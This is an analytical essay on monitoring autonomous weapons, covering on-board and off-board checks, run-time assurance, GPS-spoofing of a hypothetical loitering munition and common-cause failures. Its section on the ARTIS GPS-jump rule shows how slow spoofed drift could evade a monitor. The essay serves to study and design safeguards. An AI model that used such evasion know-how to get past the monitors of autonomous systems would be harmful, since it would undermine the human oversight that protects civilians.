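# Monitoring autonomous weapons from outside the platform

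## On-board and off-board monitoring of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some drones fit this definition, as do ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles and, if the definition is read literally, landmines. Whoever activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats this uncertainty as a core problem with these weapons.

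Monitoring is a partial remedy in which a device or a person checks what the weapon is doing while it operates and steps in if something goes wrong. The monitor can be on the weapon (on-board monitoring) or elsewhere (off-board monitoring). Weapons buyers now face the practical question of how much of each a weapon should have. On 30 September 2026, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, set up Project Agincourt to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Army guidance issued the next day calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles, by fiscal year 2028.

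The definition above closely follows the one in the US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). States have debated definitions for more than a decade without agreeing on one. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) argue that this debate starts from a mistaken premise, because autonomy is not a class of weapons but a set of functions that designers can add to almost any weapon. This distinction is useful for monitoring because a drone may both navigate and recognise targets by itself, and a check on its navigation gives no warning when target recognition fails.

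### A munition outside its area

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and dives on a target when its sensors find one. In a hypothetical example, a commander authorises one to attack air-defence radars inside a square ten kilometres on a side, for one hour, and only while no friendly unit is in the square. A weapon's mission limits are the area, time, target types and conditions within which a commander authorises it to act.

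Half an hour into the flight, false navigation signals shift the munition's calculated position by six kilometres. The on-board software places it two kilometres inside the eastern edge of the square, detects no violation and transmits a normal status to the operator. The munition is actually four kilometres outside the square. A ground radar that takes no data from the munition detects it there, and the radar crew can see on their map that it has left its area.

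A platform is any vehicle, munition or fixed installation that carries a weapon and its controlling software. Here it is the airframe, with its warhead, sensors and software. An on-board monitor is a check carried by the platform that compares the platform's state or commands with set limits, as the boundary check in the software does. An off-board monitor is a person or system outside the platform, such as the radar and its crew, that observes the platform's behaviour and compares it with what someone expected or permitted.

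Every component on the munition is working, and the boundary check calculates correctly from a false input. The Department of Defense would still count this as a failure, because its definition of failure lists jamming, spoofing (sending false signals) and decoys alongside malfunctions and coding errors.

The radar report could also be wrong. For example, the radar crew might have mistaken another drone for the munition. A six-kilometre gap between the two position reports does not show which is right, but it gives people a reason to investigate that the munition's own status message did not.

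An operator at a screen many kilometres away is off-board, but everything on that screen may be telemetry, which is data the platform sends about itself. In that case, the operator sees a dot inside the square and repeats the munition's error. The radar adds independent observation, which is data from sensors that do not depend on the platform. The location of the software can also blur the boundary between on-board and off-board. Conn and colleagues point out that a weapon's recognition software may run on the vehicle or on computers elsewhere, and that an error in one component can cause errors in others. Moving a check to a computer on the ground therefore helps little if the check still uses data from the same faulty sensor.

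### Observe, compare, decide, intervene

Every monitor, on the platform or off it, works in four steps. It observes something about the weapon and compares the observation with a limit or an expectation. Then the monitor, or the person using it, decides whether the difference matters and intervenes if it does. A monitor can fail at any of these steps. In the example, the on-board monitor fails at the first step, so it never reaches the other three.

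Comparing a weapon's behavior with its limits is easy when the limit is a boundary on a map, but other limits are much less sharp. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan argues that the Pentagon's definition of a "specific target group" leaves open whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one. Even an observer with a perfect view of a drone chasing a single tank therefore cannot tell whether the drone is within its limits, because nobody has said what the limits are.

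The decision step needs a threshold tight enough to stop bad missions but loose enough that the monitor does not keep aborting good ones. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from Dstl, the British defence laboratory, warns against overly tight automatic safeguards in general, because a system that spends most of its time in a safe stationary state is not much use.

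Intervention can be crude. In one arrangement that Dstl describes, a simple monitor replaces a failed output with a default value, which may be just good enough for the system to stop safely. Engineers use the term run-time assurance for a design in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller when it approaches a safety limit. Some existing weapons have fail-safe mechanisms that deactivate them, cancel the mission or make them self-destruct in situations that their programming does not allow. Intervention from outside the platform usually means sending a radio command or telephoning someone who can send one.

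Whether an outcome is safe depends on where the weapon is. Dstl gives the example of a car, which is safe when stopped in a parking space but not in the middle lane of a motorway. A loitering munition cannot stand still, so somebody has to decide beforehand where it should go when a monitor trips.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which the directive repeats, combine these steps in one requirement. Designers must build AI capabilities that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and there must be a way to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The principles do not specify whether detection should happen on the platform or outside it.

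### Watching and stopping

Monitoring is distinct from control, although people often use the terms interchangeably. The radar crew in the example can see that the munition has strayed, but they can't intervene unless they have a channel to it or a quick way to reach its operator. The operator has an abort command, but nothing on the operator's screen shows a need to use it.

Official language tends to emphasize stopping the weapon. The Department of Defense calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" when its design lets operators intervene and end an engagement, including after a failure, before unacceptable damage occurs. Operators cannot stop a failure in time unless they notice it, so the definition implicitly requires observation too. The department's directive also calls for interfaces that give operators transparent feedback on the system's status. In the example, such a status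 display would have shown nothing wrong.

Three common phrases describe how far people take part:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected or approved.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon engages by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene after activation.

All three describe a person's authority without specifying what that person can see. Until the explosion, a supervisor "on the loop" who has only telemetry may approve of everything the weapon does.

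The US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, despite the common belief that it does, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US targeting doctrine may be moving further towards supervision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The report quotes the new text, which envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official was describing the present. If such systems come into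 use, the human's role will be mostly monitoring, and its effectiveness will depend heavily on what the human can observe.

A human observer outside the platform may also fail, even with a good view and a working abort command. Boulanin and colleagues report that people are poor supervisors of autonomous systems by default. The more reliable a system seems, the less attention they pay to it, and in a crisis they often cannot rebuild a picture of the situation in time. The study attributes two incidents in Iraq in 2003, in which Patriot air-defence systems fired on friendly forces, to this failure to rebuild the picture. The officer in charge of the Patriots described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People can also make the opposite error and disregard a machine that is giving them correct information. The study cites the destruction of Iran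 Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes in 1988 as an example.

### How much outside observation weapons normally have

Landmines are at one extreme, since nobody supervises a mine once it is in the ground. Armies have had to rely on fences and warning signs to keep people away. These measures did little to reduce the danger to civilians, and the Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The American directive does not cover mines.

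A ship's crew can monitor its close-in guns well, using the ship's other sensors, but has very little time to act. This counts as off-board monitoring if the platform is defined, most sensibly, as the gun mount with its own radar and fire-control computer. Armed forces let these guns and other air-defence weapons fire by themselves because people are too slow to respond between spotting a missile and having to hit it. Supervisors therefore mostly choose when to switch the weapon on and off, and they use radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft away while it is active. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle, work in much the same way, and the operator can turn the system off but does not vet each shot. Robotic sentry guns have had closer human involvement, since at the time of the 2020 study they passed each detected target to a control centre for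 the decision to fire.

How closely loitering munitions can be observed varies by design. Boulanin and colleagues found that makers intend most of them to operate under supervision, either through on-board sensors and a communication link that let the user follow events and intervene, or through external surveillance systems that monitor the munition and its surroundings. The first arrangement depends on the munition's own equipment, as in the example, while the second provides a separate view, as the ground radar did.

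Uncrewed aircraft and vessels usually send telemetry to their operators. An aircraft near friendly forces will often appear on radar as well, but a small boat far out at sea may not, and an underwater vehicle is hard even to communicate with. Tan says Project Whiplash, an American effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon.

Groups of drones raise the problem of numbers. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, two researchers on human–robot interaction whose work the 2020 study cites, proposed a formula for safe staffing:

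N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people needed, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads on them; the extra person is a safety officer. For example, ten drones with one payload each would need twenty-one people. An army that buys drones to save manpower is unlikely to provide that many, so each drone in a large group will probably get much less human attention than a single drone does.

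The 2020 study states that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision. What it reports about mines shows that this is not quite right, and the claim is now six years old. Tan interprets the US directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. Tan adds that the Pentagon has never said so directly, but knows of no report to the contrary.

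### The claim to test

The opening case suggests that an autonomous weapon needs both on-board and off-board monitoring, and that reviewers should challenge a design without both before a state buys or uses it, either by asking for a justification or by refusing approval.

An on-board monitor reacts quickly and keeps working when the link is down. An outside observer can catch a false position fix that the platform cannot detect. Monitors may also make a weapon easier to approve because, as Dstl argues, engineers who have confidence in a simple conventional monitor need less confidence in the AI component it guards.

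But one well-chosen example does not establish a general rule. When a gun has only seconds to fire, an outside observer may see the error clearly and still be too late to stop it. There may be no friendly radar covering enemy territory, and an enemy can try to jam or imitate any channel that can stop a weapon. Armed forces will also object that outside monitoring would make them miss targets. The Department of Defense says explicitly that minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The value of outside monitoring for a particular design therefore depends largely on whether the observer's errors are really independent of the platform's, and whether anyone who sees the weapon go wrong can stop it in time.

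## How on-board monitors work

The boundary check on the loitering munition is one of several kinds of on-board monitor. Others test the hardware, keep a variable such as speed within limits, or search the platform's data for signs of a fault. Engineers developed many of these checks for civil drones and research aircraft. A loitering munition is also a small aircraft with an autopilot, so much of the method applies to it too.

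### What the monitors check

Built-in tests check whether the hardware is working. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) mention two common ones in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. In a "heartbeat" test, a component sends a regular signal and the monitor raises an alarm when it stops. A reasonableness check rejects readings outside a plausible range. ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, gives the example of an electronic compass whose output format allows numbers in the billions, although only 0 to 360 degrees makes sense as a heading. Such tests are easy to run, but a wrong heading of 90 degrees would still pass the range check.

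Limits on variables are nearly as simple. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, lists time in the air, altitude, speed and area of operation among the variables a monitor can limit. A limit on area is usually called a geofence. The paper describes a German feasibility study for cargo drones in which a monitor ends the flight if the aircraft crosses the geofence, to keep it from flying over a populated area. Ending the flight is a harder choice with a munition, because it would come down with a live warhead.

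Engineers can use a formal specification language to write rules for how sensor readings should relate to each other, and software then checks these rules during the flight. This can catch contradictions between readings that a limit on one variable would miss. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, by Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, describes such a monitor for ARTIS, a family of research drones at the German Aerospace Center. Its specification language, Lola, treats each sensor as a stream of values from which the monitor computes further streams, such as averages or the time since the last change of flight mode. One rule reports an error if landing takes longer than twenty seconds.

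Another ARTIS rule looks for jumps in the GPS position. It compares the distance between two successive positions with the distance that the aircraft's measured velocity allows, and it reports an invalid signal if the gap exceeds one metre. This check would have caught a sudden six-kilometre jump in the munition's position. A patient attacker might still get through. ARTIS takes fifty readings a second, so a tolerance of one metre per reading lets a false position drift by up to 50 m/s, which adds up to six kilometres in two minutes. (This is an illustration based on the published threshold. Other parts of the navigation software might reject the signal sooner.)

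The ARTIS team ran its rules on log files and then on a flight computer connected to a simulated world. Running three monitors at once did not change the flight software's update rate. The monitors are therefore light enough to run in flight, but the experiments did not measure how many faults they catch. The monitors shared a computer with the flight controls. In later work on the same aircraft, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) moved the monitor to a separate programmable chip, with formal guarantees that it does not interfere with normal operation. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues) describes fitting a similar monitor to electric aircraft made by Volocopter.

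### Learned detectors

Hand-written rules cover only the faults that somebody thought of. A learned anomaly detector models normal behaviour from flight data and flags departures from it. Tan, Minn and colleagues, in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, combined rules and learning in a system called RADD. It has five learned models and 44 rules, which an algorithm extracted largely from flight logs. RADD raises an alarm if the data break a rule or if most of the models classify a data point as abnormal.

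The team tested RADD in a simulator with six kinds of trouble. The table gives the percentage of data points that each part of the system flagged.

| Simulated condition | Rules alone | Models alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wind, mission fails | 99.40 | 75.07 | 99.40 |
| Weaker wind, mission succeeds | 96.93 | 1.17 | 96.93 |
| Actuator at 70% capacity | 28.08 | 64.25 | 68.08 |
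| Roll sensor stuck | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Barometer stuck at zero | 100 | 2.52 | 100 |
| Engine shut off in flight | 98.64 | 91.89 | 98.64 |
| Normal flight (false alarms) | 2.33 | 0.58 | 2.33 |

RADD's reported detection rate of 93.84% is the plain average of the first six results in the last column. The rate is measured per data point, so it somewhat understates how well RADD detects a lasting fault. With a weak actuator, for example, RADD flagged only 68% of the points, but it would probably raise an alarm fairly soon. However, some of the faults were easy to detect, such as the stuck roll sensor that showed the drone as upside down throughout the mission. The learned models improved on the rules in only one of the six tests, and no test involved false GPS data, the fault in the munition example.

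RADD's false-alarm rate is 2.33% (the paper's comparison with an older detector gives 2.92%). It needs about 1.3 seconds to analyse each data point on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, so an hour's flight yields about 2,800 points and roughly 65 false alarms. Most of the false alarms were isolated, so Tan and colleagues suggest alerting the operator only after several suspicious points in a row. This slows the response to real faults, and a munition flying at 40 m/s covers 52 metres during each 1.3-second analysis.

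RADD is meant to tell a human operator which rule the drone has broken. When the researchers showed anomalous flights to twenty computer science students, eighteen could identify the problem from RADD's rules, but only three could from the raw data. If a munition has lost contact, however, this explanation can't reach an operator.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance gives the monitor a way to act by itself. In ASTM's standard, the software under supervision is the "complex function". It can be anything that its makers have not developed to normal aviation safety standards, such as a neural network. The parts around it must meet whatever level of assurance a safety assessment demands. They work as follows:

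1. An input manager checks the incoming data for impossible values and for readings that contradict each other.
2. A safety monitor compares the complex function's commands, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a trigger threshold.
3. As long as nothing crosses the threshold, a switch passes the complex function's commands on unchanged.
4. If something does cross it, the monitor selects a trusted recovery function, and the switch passes on that function's commands instead.
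5. The monitor may return control to the complex function once its behaviour is acceptable again.

The threshold lies inside a second set of limits, the predefined bounds, which leaves the recovery function room to work before the system reaches them. If the system goes past the predefined bounds, run-time assurance has failed.

Returning control needs particular care in a weapon, because a backup that has just turned a munition away from its boundary could immediately return control to the software that took it there. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which keep the backup in charge until a set condition holds, such as a human operator having assessed the problem and returned control. Waiting for an operator seems the better default for a weapon, although it requires a working link.

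Designers must also work out the conditions in which the whole arrangement works. ASTM defines this coverage as an intersection of two sets:

D<sub>RTA</sub> = D<sub>RF</sub> ∩ D<sub>M</sub>

D<sub>M</sub> contains the conditions in which at least one monitor can reliably detect misbehaviour. D<sub>RF</sub> contains those in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Designers must ensure that the system operates only in conditions that belong to both sets, because a monitor cannot keep the aircraft safe without a recovery function, and a recovery function needs a monitor to trigger it.

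The US military has used the same idea to make flight tests safer. TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments) adds a processor called the Watchdog to an autonomous aircraft. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) explains that the test director sets the safety limits and the responses beforehand. If the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog takes control from the autonomy software and sends commands directly to the autopilot. The developers wrote responses for crossing a boundary, coming too close to another vehicle and exceeding the aircraft's own limits. They demonstrated the system on a research drone. Demonstrations show that a takeover can work, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail.

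### How early the monitor must act

ASTM leaves designers to decide where the threshold should be. Hobbs and colleagues say the monitor should pass a command only if the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits from the resulting state. They call the set of such states the safe set. Their example of a state outside it is a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not broken any limit yet, but it will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

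In symbols, a state x is in the safe set if

φ(t; x) ∈ C for every t ≥ 0

where φ(t; x) is the state that the vehicle reaches after following its backup for a time t, and C is the set of permitted states. An on-board computer can test this by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checking whether it breaks a limit. The simulation cannot run forever, so it has to end somewhere that the vehicle can safely remain. For a car this may be a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft can use a loiter circle, at least until it runs out of fuel.

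Suppose the munition flies at 40 m/s and its backup is a level turn at 30 degrees of bank, which it continues into a circle. (The numbers are an illustration and assume no wind.) The radius of the turn is

R = v² / (g tan θ) = 40² / (9.81 × tan 30°) ≈ 282 m

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the bank angle. If the munition is flying straight at the boundary, it gets 282 metres closer before the turn starts to take it away again. A reaction time of one second adds another 40 metres. The monitor must therefore act about 320 metres before the boundary.

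That one second has to cover several delays. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), first published in 2017, separates the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor to decide and switch, and the time for the backup to begin its manoeuvre. The munition also needs a moment to roll into the turn.

The required distance depends heavily on the backup. Hobbs and colleagues consider a simplified case in which the vehicle can only turn one way. Their formula implies that a vehicle flying parallel to the boundary may need two turn radii of clearance, or about 565 metres here, because its only turn may first take it towards the boundary. A backup that can turn either way avoids this problem but takes more work to verify. A steady 10 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary would raise the 320 metres to about 450.

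A cautious monitor also reduces the area the munition can use. If it turns the munition back 320 metres before each edge of the ten-kilometre square, it closes off about an eighth of the area that the commander authorised. Designers therefore have an incentive to trim the margin, which is reasonable as long as the backup still has room to work.

The calculation depends on a correct position. In the opening example, the false position is two kilometres inside the boundary, more than six times the distance the munition needs, so the monitor does nothing. Designers can add a margin for ordinary navigation errors, but not for an error of six kilometres, because no point in the square is more than five kilometres from an edge and the munition would have nowhere to fly.

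### Speed, and working without a link

On-board monitors are best at reacting quickly. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his instructor, watching from another jet, made three radio calls telling him to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over. It rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

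The instructor was in effect an off-board monitor. He saw the danger before the automatic system acted, but the only person who could respond to his call was unconscious. Auto GCAS had direct access to the controls. Its designers made it wait until late in the dive because a system that takes over too early annoys pilots. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

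Auto GCAS did not need a radio link either, which would be a large advantage for a weapon under jamming. But a monitor may still need a link even if it is on board. The TACE Watchdog, for example, receives information about its surroundings from a ground station by radio, so some of its checks may depend on that link. Anyone who claims that a monitor works without a link should be able to show where each of its inputs comes from.

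On-board monitors also depend on the equipment around them. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery when a subsystem that supports it has failed, because with bad navigation data it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This rule is sensible in a jet, where the pilot is usually conscious and can still fly. A munition has no pilot, and one fault may disable both its controls and its monitor (a common-cause failure).

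### A safe vehicle and a lawful target

The monitors described above check position, speed, fuel, sensor faults and distance from the ground or other aircraft, but not whether a target is lawful. Auto GCAS, for example, intervenes only to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, so it would not stop a pilot from bombing a hospital. The TACE Watchdog comes from a military programme, but its limits also concern the safety of the test range and the aircraft.

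The recovery half of run-time assurance looks feasible for targeting, because a munition can break off its attack and return to its loiter circle, at least until the last moments of the dive. Detection is much harder. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, and to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A monitor would need a simple, trusted way to recognise when the weapon's targeting software has got this wrong. If engineers had a simple and reliable way to tell a radar truck from a bus, they would probably use it in the targeting software itself. Without one, D<sub>M</sub> does not include this kind of error, so by ASTM's definition the system does not cover it.

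Monitors can still check for conditions that make an unlawful attack less likely. The munition in the example targets air-defence radars, so a monitor could block any dive on an object that does not transmit on a listed frequency. This check would rule out most buses, but it would not show whose radar is transmitting or whether people are sheltering beside it.

A geofence can reduce the danger to civilians too, but only because a person has judged what is inside it. That judgement can go out of date during the flight. The commander authorised the attack on the condition that no friendly unit was in the square, but a check on position, speed or fuel will not detect a unit that drives in after launch.

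## Why an on-board monitor can fail together with the weapon

In the opening example, one false position caused the munition to leave its area and prevented the boundary check from detecting the error. Any number of additional boundary checks using the same position would also have failed. A monitor adds protection only to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the weapon it monitors.

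Common-cause failures like this one are therefore the main threat to on-board monitoring. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of fitting spare equipment. The nuclear industry has led the work on them, and its first guideline for modelling them dates from 1975.

### What the monitor and the weapon can share

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, looks for groups of components that are alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because a single cause could make the whole group fail. Almost everything inside a loitering munition belongs to one group by these criteria.

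The monitor and the weapon can share physical parts. Mud on a shared camera lens affects both the monitor and the targeting software, and a crash of a shared processor stops both. A dead battery usually prevents the weapon from starting an attack, so it is less worrying, but a munition already in its dive will keep falling. Vibration, heat or shrapnel can reach every part of a small airframe at once. Even large aircraft have this problem. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment comes later in this section, mention a crash in which one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

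A second processor running the same program does not protect against errors in that program, because both copies make the same mistake on the same input. The spare is still useful against hardware failure, since identical chips tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* draws this contrast and warns that the success of spare hardware does not automatically carry over to software.

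A machine-learning monitor can also fail together with the weapon if both learned from the same data. Suppose the targeting software learned to recognise radar trucks from images that included no buses with roof equipment. If it mistakes such a bus for a radar truck, a monitor trained on the same images will probably do the same, even if its makers used a different kind of neural network.

Finally, the monitor and the weapon may receive the same wrong instruction. If an officer enters one corner of the square incorrectly, the navigation software and the boundary check will both use the wrong square. A safeguard can also follow a bad rule. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* describes a light show of 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical glitch, as many as 440 of them attempted emergency landings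 in the Yarra River, and almost 350 ended up in the water. An emergency landing is a sensible response to a fault, but apparently nothing in the drones' instructions ruled out landing on water.

### The beta-factor calculation

Suppose that two monitors each miss 1 fault in 100. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same fault 1 time in 10,000, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The beta-factor model corrects this figure for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each monitor's misses comes from a cause that affects both monitors, and that the remaining misses are independent:

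P(both miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Here p is the chance that one monitor misses a fault. The term βp covers faults that both monitors miss because of a shared cause, and the squared term covers faults that they miss for separate reasons. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, the chance that both monitors miss a fault is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. This is almost eleven times the chance calculated by assuming that the monitors fail independently.

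The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears. (All these figures are illustrations.)

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Faults that both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Adding monitors hardly helps if they share a cause of failure. With β at 10%, a third such monitor lowers the chance that all of them miss a fault from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999, whereas three independent monitors would all miss only one fault in a million. Adding more monitors cannot lower the chance below βp, which is 1 in 1,000 here. Money for a third copy of the boundary check would be better spent on removing the shared cause.

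The calculation is the same for a weapon's controller and its monitor, provided that each fails once in 100 missions. But it needs a value for β, and a new weapon has no long record of failures from which to estimate one. Measuring β by testing is slow. If engineers inject 300 faults into the two monitors above, then even with β at 10% there is a 72% chance that they will see no joint miss, and they might conclude that the monitors are independent. They would need about 2,800 faults for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testing gets harder as the required reliability rises. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that at very high levels of reliability experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They also reject independence as an axiom, because the arguments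 for it are too weak.

β is even harder to interpret in war, because it is an average over faults that occur by chance, and an enemy chooses which fault to cause. *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) lists jamming, spoofing, hacking and physical threats as ways to make an autonomous system undependable. If an enemy knows that the navigation software and the boundary check share a satellite receiver, it can attack the receiver every time. β is 1 for that attack, whatever its average over chance faults.

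### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One remedy for shared software faults is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, the majority will almost always be right.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the mistakes in separately written programs are unrelated. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with each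 other. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

They then ran the students' 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

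One pair of programs shows what this could mean for a monitor. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. Chance alone would have given an overlap of less than one. If program 20 had been the monitor for program 8, it would have been correct on 99.9% of all inputs and wrong on every input where program 8 needed correcting. (The two might sometimes have given different wrong answers, which would at least have revealed a disagreement. The published counts do not separate these cases.)

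About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student who had to check whether three points lie on a straight line tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson thought these shared faults may have occurred because some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

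Knight and Leveson's result came from one application and from programs of at most about a thousand lines, and they said explicitly that it did not show N-version programming to be useless. Some supporters of the method still objected, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### What later work made of the result

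Later research has mostly confirmed that separately developed programs don't fail independently, but it also suggests that joint failures can be reduced. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory. Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically why independence is unlikely when all teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller then showed that requiring teams to use different methods could reduce joint failures, in principle to below the rate expected by chance. The paper also cites an experiment by Cai and others in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process greatly reduced the number of joint failures.

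*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write software. It used the original specification, models from several makers and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a given circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This error appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several makers.

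Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures and two better programs could usually outvote it. About two thirds of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst groups failed 419 times because most of their programs made the same mistake, which voting could not correct.

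The results of these experiments do not apply directly to run-time assurance, because the monitor's job is different from the controller's and much simpler. A boundary check does not have to recognise a radar truck, so it cannot make the controller's recognition errors. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, this is a strong form of forced diversity, and a good reason to prefer a simple monitor to a second copy of the controller. However, every program in the experiments received correct input data. On a weapon, even two very different programs can fail together if they depend on the same wrong position or instruction.

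### Rockets that carry their own destruct system

American space launch sites have moved their most important monitor from outside the rocket to on board, which complicates the view that an important monitor belongs outside the platform.

A rocket that strays can kill people on the ground, so launch sites need a way to destroy it or shut down its engines. Traditionally, radars track the rocket and a safety officer on the ground sends a destruct command by radio. *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics*, by engineers at the Spanish company SENER, explains that the radars and the human decision kept this safeguard independent of the rocket's own controls. But the system required an expensive ground network with a line of sight to the rocket, and communication and human reaction added delay. *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, in the trade publication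 Mobility Engineering, says the officer has only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide.

The newer arrangement automates the decision to end a flight on board the rocket. NASA's 2019 presentation *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* describes a unit that weighs less than three pounds. Engineers load a set of rules before launch. During the flight, the unit tracks the rocket with satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, and it ends the flight if the rocket breaks a rule. Removing the officer from the decision saves three to five seconds. At an illustrative speed of two kilometres a second, a rocket covers six to ten kilometres in that time, so the range can let it fly closer to the boundary.

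This on-board monitor is credible because its designers kept it separate from the rocket's guidance. NASA calls it an independent, self-contained subsystem. It has redundant processors and navigation sensors, and the US government developed its software. NASA's requirements rule out a single point of failure, except on rockets that carry only one unit. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American test ranges use, also includes an analysis of single-point failures. The monitor may still share some equipment with the rocket, since NASA's parts list for the tracking sensors includes the vehicle battery. Being outside the vehicle is one way to keep a monitor separate, and the old system relied on that distance, but the new one relies largely on separate equipment and separate authorship.

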